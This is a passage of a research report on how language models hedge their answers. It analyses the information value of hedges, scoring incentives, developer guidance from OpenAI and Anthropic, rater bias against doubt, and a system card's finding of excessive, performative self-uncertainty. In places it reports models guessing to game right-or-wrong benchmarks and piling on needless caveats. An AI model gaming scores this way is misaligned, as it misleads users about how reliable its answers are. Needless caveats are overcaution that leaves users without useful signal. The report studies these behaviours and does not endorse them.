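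In general, a reader should check an answer when its chance of being wrong exceeds $C/L$, which is 25% here. The value of a hedge therefore depends on the reader. Someone looking up drug doses might lose 20 by relying on an error, which lowers the threshold to 5%. Even the selective speaker's plain answers are wrong more often than that, so this reader should check everything, and the hedges save nothing. For someone who would lose only 2, the threshold is 50%. Without hedges, this reader should rely on every answer, for a total loss of 60. The selective speaker's hedges reduce that to 50. The inflated speaker's hedges don't help, because a hedged answer has only a 32% chance of being wrong, which is below the threshold.

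Studies of language models often measure AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. Random guessing would score 0.5. The selective speaker scores 0.8, the inflated speaker 0.53 and the blanket speaker 0.5. *MRI-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of questions about MRI scanners, reports an AUROC of about 0.5 for hedging in the free-text answers of all four models it analysed.

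### Calibrated and still useless

A speaker can be perfectly calibrated and still give no signal about which answers are right. Suppose the blanket speaker attaches "70% likely" to all 100 answers, and 70 are right. The figure is correct, but it doesn't help the reader find the 30 wrong answers. Bröcker (2008) makes the same point about weather in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*. A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day will always be calibrated, but few people would call the forecast informative.

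What this forecaster lacks is resolution, which is how far the frequency of truth differs between claims marked in different ways. The standard way to separate it from calibration starts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the claim was true, 0 if it was false). Lower scores are better. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives the formula that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973:

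$$\text{Brier score} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k - P_k)^2 \;-\; \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k - \bar f)^2 \;+\; \bar f(1-\bar f)$$

Here the speaker gave the probability $P_k$ to $n_k$ of the $N$ claims, a fraction $f_k$ of those were true, and $\bar f$ is the fraction of all claims that were true. The first term measures miscalibration, the second measures resolution, and the third depends only on how hard the questions are. For the speaker who always says 70%, the score is 0 − 0 + 0.21.

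Suppose the selective speaker is badly overconfident and gives 95% to the plain answers and 80% to the hedged ones, but only 90% of the plain answers and 37% of the hedged ones are right. The miscalibration term is 0.072, the resolution is 0.067, and the total is 0.215, slightly worse than the score for saying 70% every time. But a reader who kept a record of past answers could replace the 95% with 90% and the 80% with 37%, which would improve the score to 0.143. No such correction would help with the constant 70%. Zhu and Ebert draw the same contrast for weather forecasts, where statistical correction can always fix reliability, their word for calibration, but cannot improve resolution.

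Inflation therefore destroys information that readers cannot recover. Adding a hedge to seven in every eight of the selective speaker's plain answers, chosen at random, would roughly reproduce the inflated speaker's hedges. This requires no knowledge of which answers were right, and nobody could reverse it, because the added hedges look just like the original ones. Bröcker proves more generally that if someone can imitate one forecaster by randomly altering the output of another, the imitation never has higher resolution than the original. This is true for any "strictly proper" score, meaning one on which forecasters get their best average result only by stating the probabilities they really believe.

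The measures are closely related. If a logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, resolution becomes the mutual information. Richardson notes that a forecast's Brier score, measured as an improvement on the constant forecast, equals the share of the possible savings that the forecast would achieve for users whose $C/L$ values are spread evenly from 0 to 1. For correctly calibrated speakers, that share is 32% with the selective speaker's hedges and about 1% with the inflated speaker's. Bröcker cautions that different scores may rank two forecasters differently when neither can imitate the other in this way.

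### The argument against hedging everything

The case against blanket hedging can be set out in steps:

1. A hedge can help a reader tell true claims from false ones only if the speaker uses it differently on the two.
2. A speaker who hedges every claim in the same way uses it no differently on the two.
3. The reader has no other way to tell this speaker's true claims from the false ones.

The reader therefore has to trust all the claims equally or check them all. Kent's warning about trivial "possibles" was partly about readers losing attention, but even a reader who carefully studied each of the blanket speaker's hundred hedges would not know which thirty answers were wrong.

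Product warnings have the same problem. Robinson, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2016), in *Efficient Warnings, Not "Wolf or Puppy" Warnings*, complain that consumers get similar warnings about serious and trivial risks, and so learn to ignore the warnings. One of their examples is California's Proposition 65, which requires businesses to warn people about chemicals linked to cancer or birth defects. They want warnings that at least let people distinguish serious risks from mild ones. A US appeals court had a different concern, the time and effort it takes to find the important warning. In a 1988 case that the legal blogger Bexis quotes, it wrote that each extra item on a label "dilutes the punch of every other item".

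Readers may also give up on warnings too early. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, note that the villagers in the fable stopped responding when about 67% of the alarms had been false, apparently without weighing the costs and benefits. Meanwhile, training may encourage models to hedge more. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined one set of answers about images, with ratings from OpenAI's GPT-4V, and found 1.48 times as many hedges in the preferred answers as in rejected ones of similar length.

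### Where the argument needs qualifying

A hedge on every answer can still teach something to someone who has never used a chatbot. This newcomer might assume that 95% of its answers are right and rely on all of them, which in the example would cost 120. Seeing "probably" a few times might persuade them that errors are common enough to justify checking everything, which would cost 100. This is consistent with the claim that hedges inform only through differences in their use, because the newcomer is comparing this speaker with others who hedge less. But the newcomer learns only about the speaker's overall reliability, which one sentence at the start of the conversation would convey just as well.

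A speaker can also put a hedge in every sentence and still be informative, as long as the hedges vary in strength. Suppose that, instead of leaving 62 answers plain, the selective speaker introduces them with "almost certainly", and divides the other 38 between "probably" and "possibly":

| Word used | Answers | Wrong | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 62 | 6 | 0.25 |
| Probably | 20 | 8 | 1.6 |
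| Possibly | 18 | 16 | 19 |

Every answer now has a hedge, yet the mutual information has gone up from 0.24 to 0.31 bits. The reader who loses 4 by relying on an error gains nothing from the extra distinction, because answers marked "probably" and answers marked "possibly" are both worth checking. The reader who loses only 2 can now check the "possibly" answers alone, and saves 14 instead of 10. Using hedges uniformly removes the information, and counting the sentences that contain a hedge cannot detect that.

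When hedging is common, a rare plain statement may become the signal. The inflated speaker leaves only eight answers plain, and seven of them are right. A plain answer from this speaker has a likelihood ratio of 0.33, nearly as strong as the selective speaker's 0.25. These eight answers account for the whole saving of 4, because the reader saves 8 by skipping the checks and loses 4 to the one error. With so few plain answers, the reader would save only 8 even if all of them were right.

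This affects how researchers should measure hedging. Ulmer and colleagues used Yule's Y, a measure of association that runs from −1 to 1, to test how closely models' verbal confidence matched whether they were right. The selective speaker scores 0.60 on Yule's Y and the inflated speaker 0.28. Because Yule's Y ignores how rarely a speaker makes a plain statement, the inflated speaker seems to do nearly half as well as the selective one, although its hedges save about a tenth as much.

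A high hedging rate may be accurate. If 80 of 100 answers were wrong, a speaker who perfectly separated the right answers from the wrong ones would hedge 80. Kent thought the most important passages in intelligence reports contained far more estimates than facts, because analysts most wanted to know the secrets that other governments guarded most closely. Hedges in those passages were justified, and removing them to reach a target rate would have misled the reader.

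The opposite problem arises when a speaker becomes more accurate and goes on hedging as before. Suppose the selective speaker improves until only 5 answers in 100 are wrong, but still hedges 80% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. That makes 4 hedges on wrong answers and 19 on right ones. Checking all 23 and paying for the remaining error costs 27, while relying on every answer would cost only 20. The likelihood ratio is still 4, but the hedges are no longer worth acting on. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, derives the limit for weather warnings. If a fraction $s$ of the answers are wrong and the speaker hedges a fraction $H$ of those, acting on the hedges beats relying on everything only when the overall hedging rate is below

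$$\frac{sH}{C/L}$$

In this case the limit is 0.05 × 0.8 / 0.25, or 16%. So a more accurate speaker has to hedge less often for the hedges to be worth heeding, unless errors also become more harmful.

Some readers would want more hedges than this. Stephenson's calculation concerns the average loss, and a reader may be more afraid of an unusually bad month. In one of his simulations, a severe event happened on average once in 30 days, and taking precautions cost a tenth of the damage. Average losses were lowest when the warning system raised a false alarm on 8% of the uneventful days, but the risk of a very large loss was lowest when it did so on 23% of them. A cautious reader can therefore have good reason to prefer generous hedging. That reason doesn't extend to hedging everything, because someone who plans to check every answer doesn't need the hedges.

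Readers usually have more to go on than the hedge. They may know that a chatbot is worse at obscure dates than at famous ones, or may notice that two of its answers conflict. Such knowledge can help them judge answers that are all hedged, but it can also make a hedge that looks informative redundant. Suppose a speaker hedges all 50 medical answers, of which 20 are wrong, and none of the 50 geography answers, of which 10 are wrong. The likelihood ratio is about 1.6, so the hedges seem to help. But the reader can already see which answers are about medicine, and within medicine the speaker hedges right and wrong answers alike. Pooling easy and hard subjects in a study can therefore make a model seem to hedge well when its hedges only identify the subject.

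### Reasons and named gaps

A hedge is more useful when the speaker explains it. "The bridge probably opened in 1932" shows only that there is some doubt. "The bridge opened in 1932 according to a local newspaper, but I found no official record" also shows the reader where to look. Kent complained that analysts who wrote "suggests" or "indicates" rarely said what had prompted the suggestion or how much weight it deserved. His essay also gives a better example, in which an officer calls an airfield "almost certainly" military because all the aircraft on it are military and many are parked in protected bays.

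An explanation can save time even when it does not help the reader tell right answers from wrong ones. If the blanket speaker names the exact gap in the evidence each time, the reader still has to check all 100 answers, but each check might take half as long. The mutual information is still zero, so a study that measured only whether hedges matched errors would miss this benefit.

The explanation has to be specific to the answer. "Sources may vary" after every date is another blanket hedge, and a model that invents a plausible reason could send the reader to check the wrong thing. Models may also fail to mention an obvious gap. *Wrong with Confidence* included questions that left out something the model needed to know, such as which person or place the question was about. The models attempted 471 answers to these questions, but stated what they were assuming or noted that something was missing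 only 27 times.

Naming a condition is less helpful if the speaker never says how likely it is. Kent described analysts who were asked for an impossible estimate and answered that something would probably continue "but only if" a list of conditions held. They hoped the reader would watch these conditions and make the estimate later, but this left the original question unanswered.

### What a hedge withholds

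So far, this report has treated a hedge as a marker that accompanies errors more or less often. Philosophers ask what a speaker does by hedging. In *Hedged Assertion*, Benton and van Elswyk (2020) start from the idea that a hedge weakens the speaker's commitment to a claim, then ask what standard a claim must meet to be stated without one. They think the most likely answer is that the speaker must know it.

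Benton and van Elswyk conclude that a hedge conveys that the speaker does not know, based on which statements sound strange together. It is jarring to say "Jane left the party, but I don't know that she did", but fine to say "Jane, I believe, left the party, but I don't know that she did". It is also odd to say "Jane, I believe, left the party; indeed, I know that she did", because someone who knew would have had no reason to say "I believe". They link this to responsibility, saying that the weaker the position a speaker claims to be in, the less the speaker has to answer for.

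Other philosophers say that to assert something is to commit to defending it if challenged, and that showing what one knows or believes is only a side effect. Benton and van Elswyk doubt that this can explain hedging. If showing the speaker's position were only a side effect, showing a weaker position should not change the commitment, but it plainly does.

Benton and van Elswyk also discuss whether a hedged assertion is an assertion at all. It might be a different act with a lower standard, such as a guess or a conjecture. That would explain why someone can say "I guess" without knowing and do nothing wrong, but it may require almost as many kinds of act as there are degrees of confidence. The philosopher Rachel McKinnon proposes one standard for both hedged and plain statements. The speaker needs reasons that support the claim, and how strong they must be depends on the context. Benton and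 van Elswyk object that this makes it unclear why anyone would hedge. If plain and hedged statements met the same standard, readers would also have no reason to trust one more than the other.

If Benton and van Elswyk are right about what hedges convey, blanket hedging can do more harm than the zeros in the first table suggest. Those figures are for a reader who knows the speaker's habits. A reader who doesn't will take the hedges in the usual way, as a sign that the speaker lacks knowledge. Suppose a reader who loses 2 by relying on an error is used to the selective speaker, and so takes each of the blanket speaker's hedges to mean a 63% chance of error. That is above the 50% threshold, so this reader checks all 100 answers, for a total loss of 100. Relying on every answer would have meant a loss of 60.

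A norm does not guarantee accuracy, however. A speaker may sincerely claim to know something and be wrong, and some philosophers think ordinary plain statements require much less than knowledge. The norm may explain why readers trust plain statements more, but only a record of how often a speaker's plain statements are true can show whether that trust is justified.

### Stacked hedges

Speakers often put several hedges on one claim, as in "I think it may possibly have opened in 1932". Kent ruled that "we believe" does not change the odds in "we believe it likely". He thought writers add it out of modesty, because "it is likely that" sounds too confident to them on its own. He sympathised and let the phrase stand, though a purist would delete it. He was stricter about doubling up on possibility, and told analysts to write "it is possible for" instead of "it may be possible for".

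Multiplying the probabilities is correct when the hedges express different doubts. If a bridge probably opened in 1932 (75%) and, if so, probably opened in May (75%), the chance that it opened in May 1932 is about 56%. A sign warning that a chemical "may increase the risk of cancer" also needs both "may" and "risk", because the chemical might be harmless and, even if it is harmful, any particular person might not become ill. In another footnote, Kent gives the example of an event that is almost certain to occur "in the delta, perhaps in Saigon itself", where "perhaps" applies only to the city and the event is still almost certain.

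When stacked hedges all express the same doubt, the information they add depends on how the speaker uses them. Suppose the selective speaker stacks hedges on 18 of the 38 hedged answers. If 16 of those 18 are wrong, the stack is as informative as "possibly" was in the graded example, and the mutual information rises from 0.24 to 0.31 bits. If the speaker instead stacks hedges out of habit on half of the hedged answers, right and wrong alike, the mutual information stays at 0.24 bits. A reader new to the speaker cannot tell whether the stacking is selective or habitual, and one who treats each hedge as a separate doubt and multiplies the probabilities may doubt the claim more than the speaker does.

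## Why speakers and models hedge more than they need to

Hedging every claim can be the best policy for a speaker, even though it doesn't help readers tell which claims are true. Someone who gets a little credit for an unhedged right answer and a lot of blame for an unhedged wrong one has good reason to hedge even claims that are very probably true. Training puts some pressure of this kind on language models, and some in the opposite direction.

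### Avoiding blame

Kent thought analysts hedged partly because they hated deciding. In ordinary speech, people say "I'd drop dead of surprise if it happened", which sounds like an estimate but doesn't specify how unlikely the event is. The written equivalents are harder to notice. Kent's colleagues would report that a country was willing "to risk" some reaction, meaning that its government had probably weighed the odds of the reaction and decided it could bear the result. This was the analysts' own guess about the government's thinking, but the wording made the judgement look like someone else's.

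Readers made excessive hedging worse by refusing to accept "we don't know". By convention, Kent's office could not write that something was impossible to estimate. In his example, an official who needs figures on Chinese missiles for 1970 assures the analysts that nobody expects accuracy, then threatens to ask people who know far less. The analysts give in and answer with grave reservations. Some of the hedges in the office's reports therefore stood in for "we can't estimate this".

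*Superforecasting* (Tetlock and Gardner, 2015) describes public forecasters doing much the same. In November 2010, a group of economists and investors warned the US Federal Reserve in an open letter that its bond purchases "risk currency debasement and inflation". Inflation stayed low. When Bloomberg asked the signatories about the letter four years later, none who replied conceded a mistake. They had given no date, amount or probability, so nobody could show that they were wrong.

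Vague words don't always protect the speaker, though. Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2019), in *When unlikely outcomes occur*, told people about forecasts that then seemed to fail, such as when an "unlikely" event happened. Forecasters lost the least credibility when they had given a number. A forecaster who said 20% had clearly allowed for the event, whereas many people take "unlikely" to mean it won't happen. A speaker who only wants to escape blame should therefore prefer "could" or "a risk of", which fit any outcome and tell the reader least.

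### When a hedge pays

A simple scoring scheme shows how blame leads to overuse. Suppose a speaker gets 1 point for a plain right answer, 0.6 for a hedged right answer, 0 for saying nothing, −0.2 for a hedged wrong answer and −*L* for a plain wrong one. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average scores are

$$\text{plain: } p - L(1-p) \qquad\qquad \text{hedged: } 0.6p - 0.2(1-p)$$

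The hedged answer does better when

$$p < \frac{L-0.2}{L+0.2}$$

If a plain error costs 1 point, the speaker should hedge anything less than 67% likely to be right. If it costs 10, the threshold rises to 96%. (Below 25%, a hedged answer scores less than silence.)

To see how this affects the reader, suppose a speaker gives 100 answers and knows exactly how likely each one is to be right. For twenty answers the chance is 99%, for thirty it is 95%, for thirty it is 80% and for twenty it is 40%. The rows differ only in the penalty for a wrong answer given without a hedge.

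| Penalty for a plain error | Speaker hedges below | Answers hedged | Chance that a hedged answer is wrong | Mutual information (bits per answer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 20 | 60% | 0.16 |
| 4 | 90% | 50 | 36% | 0.14 |
| 10 | 96% | 80 | 24% | 0.06 |
| 100 | 99.6% | 100 | 20% | 0 |

The speaker knows as much in the last row as in the first, but in the last row the reader learns nothing. Every hedge is still sincere, because even the best answers have a 1% chance of being wrong.

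The incentive to hedge depends on how many points a hedge loses on a right answer, as well as on the penalty for plain errors. In general, a speaker should hedge when the odds of being right are lower than the points a hedge saves on a wrong answer divided by the points it loses on a right one. With a 1-point penalty for plain errors, the confidence below which a speaker should hedge would rise from 67% to 89% if a hedged right answer earned 0.9 instead of 0.6. If hedging a right answer lost no points, the speaker should hedge everything short of certainty. Penalizing silence also adds hedges, but at low confidence. Once refusing to answer loses 0.2 points, as was roughly the case for Kent's analysts, a hedged guess is never worse than silence, however unlikely it is to be right.

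A high threshold is sometimes appropriate, since someone looking up a drug dose may well want a warning on anything below 96%. But if the penalty reflects the speaker's embarrassment rather than the reader's loss, the threshold may suit no reader. Words for different degrees of confidence would help, but "almost certainly" and "possibly" both score 0.6 here, so the speaker has no reason to choose between them carefully.

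### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

In May 2024, OpenAI published the first edition of its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. It ranked outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

The scores in the previous example follow OpenAI's ranking, but so would many others. With a penalty of 0.3 for a plain error, the speaker in the table should never hedge, and with a penalty of 100, the speaker should hedge every answer. The ranking is therefore compatible with almost any amount of hedging. How much a model hedges depends on the sizes of the gaps between the scores, which OpenAI did not give.

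The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* kept the ranking but added a note that the ranking does not mean models should avoid expressing uncertainty. It also added a rule of thumb that models should communicate uncertainty whenever this "would (or should) influence the user's behavior". That is close to the test a reader would choose, since a hedge that changes no decision doesn't help the reader. Models should consider both how unsure they are and how much harm an error could do.

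OpenAI's worked examples show what it considers a needless hedge. One concerns the MD5 hash of "hello", a 32-character string that a standard program computes from the text. This hash appears in many programming tutorials, so a model can know it by heart. OpenAI accepts the right string when the model gives it plainly or with the reason for trusting it, but finds "minor issues" when the model adds "If I remember correctly". A model is unlikely to have memorised the hash of "gremlin", so OpenAI wants it to admit being unsure and suggest a program. Giving a wrong string is a violation even with "I believe", but it is worse without it.

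The examples do not follow the ranking exactly. The ranking puts any hedged wrong answer below no answer, but on a hard mathematics problem, a wrong answer that names the assumption it depends on gets the same "minor issues" label as an honest report of failure. A response that only says the question is too hard is labeled a violation. OpenAI seems to give credit for a hedge that shows the user where the solution may have gone wrong, which the five-step ranking does not account for.

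OpenAI's advice on wording is coarse. It wants models to use conversational language and avoid percentages unless someone asks for numbers. A model should say "I don't know" or "I'm not sure" when it has no leading guess, and "I think", "I believe" or "It might be" when it has one with a decent chance of being wrong. Kent put "we believe" at about 75% and assigned no odds to "might". A model could follow OpenAI's advice while using the last three phrases interchangeably, and its users could not tell a 75% answer from a 35% one.

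OpenAI has since updated the document, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The December 2025 update was mainly about teenagers. The August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false premises. OpenAI mentioned no change to the ranking or the rule of thumb in either announcement.

Written guidance sets out how a model should behave, which may differ from how it does behave. OpenAI said in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) that it would give the Spec to researchers and to the people who rate answers for training. By the time it published *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it was also testing models against the Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026) present a suite of such tests in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. The Spec covers much besides hedging, so a good overall score would not show that a model hedges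 well.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives less detailed advice on wording. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, it asks for calibrated confidence and lists needless caveats among the signs of excessive caution, so neither company wants blanket hedging.

### Cheap talk

The scoring scheme depends on someone checking the answers and awarding points. Often nobody does, and a speaker can say "probably" or "possibly" without penalty. Economists call such messages cheap talk. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel worked out how much cheap talk can convey when the speaker and the listener want different things.

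Suppose a speaker knows the probability that each claim is true, and all probabilities from 0 to 100% are equally common. The reader wants to trust each claim in proportion to its probability, so a claim that is 70% likely gets 70% trust. To be safe, the speaker wants the reader to trust it 5 percentage points less. For both, the loss grows with the square of the distance between the reader's trust and the level they want, so a large miss is much worse than a small one.

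Exact reports cannot last in this situation. If the reader believed them, the speaker would describe an 85% claim as 80%. A reader who knew this would add the 5 points back, the speaker would then take off 10, and so on. Coarse words can survive because, when two words are far apart in meaning, the honest one is often closer to what the speaker wants. With a 5-point difference, Crawford and Sobel's formula allows at most three words. One covers claims above about 87%, another covers 53% to 87%, and the last covers everything lower. For a claim right at the 87% boundary, the top word would lead the reader to assume about 93%, and the middle word 70%. The speaker would like the reader to assume about 82%, halfway between, and so has no reason to prefer either word.

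If the speaker wants 10 points less trust than is warranted, only two words can remain informative, one for confidence below 70% and one for confidence above it. At 25 points or more, no word is informative, so the reader assumes 50% whatever the speaker says, and the speaker may as well hedge everything. The same limits apply to a speaker who wants too much trust.

Hedges can also stay meaningless when speakers and readers want exactly the same thing. If readers ignore hedges, speakers gain nothing by choosing them carefully, and readers are right to ignore hedges that are chosen carelessly. Neither side can fix this alone, so blanket hedging could persist after its original cause has gone.

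Cheap-talk theory fits chatbots only loosely. A model may not anticipate how readers will react, although its developer may, and can retrain the model once they have reacted. The theory also assumes that a message has no direct consequences for the speaker, which is no longer true when users check answers and leave for a competitor. OpenAI's advice amounts to roughly three levels (a plain answer, a leading guess and no guess), but this is weak evidence of a conflict of interest, because OpenAI recommends those phrases for sounding natural, and people with identical interests also use imprecise words.

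### How far the comparison with grade inflation holds

Hedge inflation resembles grade inflation. Harvard's Office of Undergraduate Education reported in October 2025 that more than 60% of undergraduate grades were As, up from about a quarter twenty years earlier. An A now gives less information about a student than it did then, much as a hedge gives less information about a claim when most claims are hedged.

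Grade inflation and hedge inflation are also both hard for one party to stop alone. In 2004, Wellesley College in Massachusetts told departments to keep the average grade in most introductory and intermediate courses to a B+ or lower. *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College* (Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana, 2014) found that departments that had to lower their grades lost enrolments and majors, and that students gave their professors worse ratings. Students penalize teachers who grade honestly when others don't, and users might likewise penalize a company whose model admits doubt when its rivals' models sound sure.

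But that example is about a model hedging more than its rivals, and there the comparison with grade inflation fails, because students like As and push grades up, while users mostly dislike hedges and push them down. Hedge inflation probably comes from the speaker's fear of blame and from habits left by training, and pressure from users works against both. A professor who gives easy As also lowers the value of every other professor's As, while a model that hedges everything mainly makes its own hedges less informative, though people who use several chatbots may come to ignore hedges in general.

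Grades also have a ceiling, so when a good student gets an A, the grade no longer distinguishes them from a brilliant one. Hedges can always get stronger. If a speaker replaced every "probably" with "possibly" and every "possibly" with "conceivably", the hedges would be inflated, but a reader who knew the speaker could translate them back.

Nobody can say with confidence that models as a whole hedge more than they used to, because there is no count of hedges across successive generations of chatbots comparable to Harvard's count of As over twenty years. In some products, hedging may be declining.

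### Scores that reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models make things up partly because of how developers score them. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so a model tuned to do well on such tests should always guess. Nine of the ten popular tests the team examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, calls this an "epidemic", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up*.

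OpenAI compared two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini almost never declined to answer, and got 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions, and got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older model scores two points higher on a leaderboard that counts only right answers, but it would score 47 points lower if the leaderboard also subtracted a point for each wrong answer.

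Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in a test's instructions. For example, the model would be told to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, and would lose 3 points for each error. For any threshold $t$, the deduction is $t/(1-t)$, so answering is worthwhile exactly when the chance of being right is above $t$. OpenAI's ranking, by contrast, does not specify how heavily to penalize an error.

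*Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) raises the objection that such penalties look only at the answer a model gives. Suppose two models choose the same wrong option, each with 40% of its probability. One has spread the other 60% over more wrong options, and the other has put it on "I don't know". The second is closer to admitting ignorance, but both lose the same number of points. The proposed remedy is to score how the model divides its probability over all the options. ("Hedging" in this work means dividing probability in this way, and not using words like "perhaps".)

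The argument about guessing explains missing refusals better than missing hedges. Right-or-wrong scoring usually ignores hedges. The SimpleQA grading instructions, for example, tell the grader to accept a hedged answer if it is right and reject it if it is wrong. A model therefore gets the same score whether it writes "I think" before every answer or only before doubtful ones. Such a test encourages models to answer, but the rest of training determines how they word their answers.

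### Raters who dislike doubt

Much of that choice comes from training on preferences. In the standard method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second program, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that 2023 chat models from the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families seldom volunteered uncertainty, even when they were wrong. They then examined the human comparisons that developers use for training and found that people tended to rate text lower when it expressed uncertainty.

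Those models are long out of date, but later work found the same bias in the programs that now do much of the rating. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached high or low confidence scores to answers and found that reward models rated the high-confidence answers higher, whatever their quality. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested language models as judges of other models' answers. Phrases about certainty affected the judgments of every model tested, including GPT-4o, and the models penalised expressions of doubt most.

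A bias against hedged answers does more harm than modestly lowering the scores of those that are right. A rater who cannot check the answer can tell only which version sounds surer. If that rater penalizes hedging equally whether the answer is right or wrong, a plain answer always scores higher, and the best policy is never to hedge.

Raters do not always prefer answers with fewer hedges. In the 2026 study of answers about images, GPT-4V's preferred answers contained more hedges than the rejected ones. One possible explanation is that raters see a hedge about a blurred detail in a picture as careful but a hedge about a date as ignorant. The preferred answers may also have been more accurate. Whether raters reward or penalize hedging probably depends on the task and their instructions.

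### Pressures towards caution

Developers also have reasons to add hedges. OpenAI's 2025 edition lists protecting the company "from legal and reputational harm" among its goals, and calls for models to express uncertainty more explicitly where a mistake could have serious consequences. Both are reasonable, and both amount to a higher penalty for an unhedged error in the scoring scheme.

A model will hedge more than it needs to if it learns to base its caution on the subject of a question instead of on the particular claim. Recognising that a question is about medicine is much easier than judging whether a particular medical answer is wrong. A model that relies on the subject will hedge well-established facts as well as shaky guesses.

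Users complain about excessive hedging. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant, then one of ChatGPT's main models, to cut "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", and said that the change reflected user feedback. These faults include sounding both too cautious and too sure, as one would expect if different pressures had shaped different kinds of answer. OpenAI published no counts, so it is unclear whether the update removed caveats from reliable answers in particular or from all answers. The remaining caveats would be more informative only in the first case.

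Together, these pressures probably make hedging uneven rather than uniformly excessive. Models can hedge too little on facts, where they state most of their errors without a hedge, and too much on subjects they were trained to treat as delicate.

### Claude Mythos Preview on its own experience

One delicate subject is the model itself. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of partners in April 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model has a section titled "Excessive uncertainty about experiences". When asked about its own experience, the model often produced sentences such as "I genuinely don't know what I am". It also raised the topic unprompted, for example when researchers let copies of it talk to each other.

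Anthropic traced some of these sentences back to the training data with influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular output. It often found passages about whether models are conscious, in material written to shape Claude's character. This didn't surprise the company, because Claude's constitution, which Anthropic uses at several stages of training, describes the model's moral status as uncertain and says Claude can acknowledge this.

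Anthropic considered the hedging partly justified, since the model probably cannot reliably observe its own workings. But it judged the model's attraction to the topic "excessive, and in some cases overly performative", and said it wanted to avoid directly training models to make such assertions.

Eleos AI Research, an organisation that studies the possible welfare of AI systems, found set phrases in 259 interviews it conducted with two earlier versions of the model. The model usually qualified talk of feelings with "something that functions like", and when it described looking inward, it reliably added that it could not verify what it reported. Its stated preferences for changes also consistently included a reduced tendency to hedge. This is weak evidence, because it is another self-report from a model whose self-reports are in doubt.

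These findings make it plausible that a model can learn to hedge out of habit on particular topics. The developer writes about a subject tentatively, and the model repeats that tone whenever the subject comes up, without necessarily weighing each claim. The uncertainty may be real, but one sentence about it at the start would be enough. Under OpenAI's 2025 guidance, which comes close to this, models should make no confident claims about their own consciousness, acknowledge the debate if pressed, and not raise the subject unprompted.

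The evidence that models hedge out of habit is not conclusive, however. Influence functions are approximate, and they would trace hedges to the same passages in the character material whether the model had learned good reasons for doubt or only the phrasing. Anthropic observed that the wording varied and that the sentences also traced to other kinds of data, such as models explaining what they can do, which suggests more than a memorised script. It did not report how often the model hedged or define how much hedging would be excessive.

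The finding also doesn't carry over easily to hedges on dates or drug doses. Nobody can look up whether the model has experiences, so nobody can test whether it hedges its false statements about them more than its true ones. Researchers can test this for ordinary facts, and a hedge that began as a habit may still be informative. If people in the training data wrote "I think" more often when they were wrong, a model that merely copied them would hedge more often on the questions people get wrong, and it would get some of those wrong too.

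## The numbers that models attach to probability words

What a reader can learn from a model's hedges depends partly on what the model means by the words. Researchers test this in three settings that are easy to confuse:

- Reading: someone writes that rain is "likely", and the model has to give the probability that the word expresses.
- Writing: the model receives a probability, such as a 70% chance of rain, and has to choose a word for it.
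- Own use: the model answers a question and hedges its own answer, as in "The bridge probably opened in 1932".

Researchers can score reading and writing fairly easily because they supply the word or the number. When a model expresses its own uncertainty, it must produce both.

### Reading: from a word to a number

Early language models could barely match probability words to probabilities. In *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability*, Sileo and Moens (2022) tested GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two small models from 2019. They paired a description of a scene with two versions of a conclusion, such as "It is certain that a man takes a picture" and "It is unlikely that a man takes a picture". People had already rated how probable each conclusion was. GPT-2 favoured the version with the better-fitting word 46% of the time and RoBERTa 53%, while guessing would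 give 50%. After training on similar examples, RoBERTa reached 84%, not far below the 90% that two researchers scored.

Later chat models did better, even without special training. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared several of them with a survey of 123 people on 17 expressions. GPT-4's median answer matched people's for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even", but differed by 15 points for "likely" and by 10 for "probable" and "unlikely". One of the researchers wrote about the study for Fortune (2026) after a journal published it, but the models tested came out in 2023 or earlier.

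In August 2026, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic published a much broader test, *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, which covered 11 expressions and 19 models, from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to small open models such as Mistral-7B. They presented each expression without a surrounding sentence and asked for a whole number from 0 (it will definitely not happen) to 100 (it definitely will). They asked each model ten times and compared the averages with those that Mosteller and Youtz had collected from studies of people.

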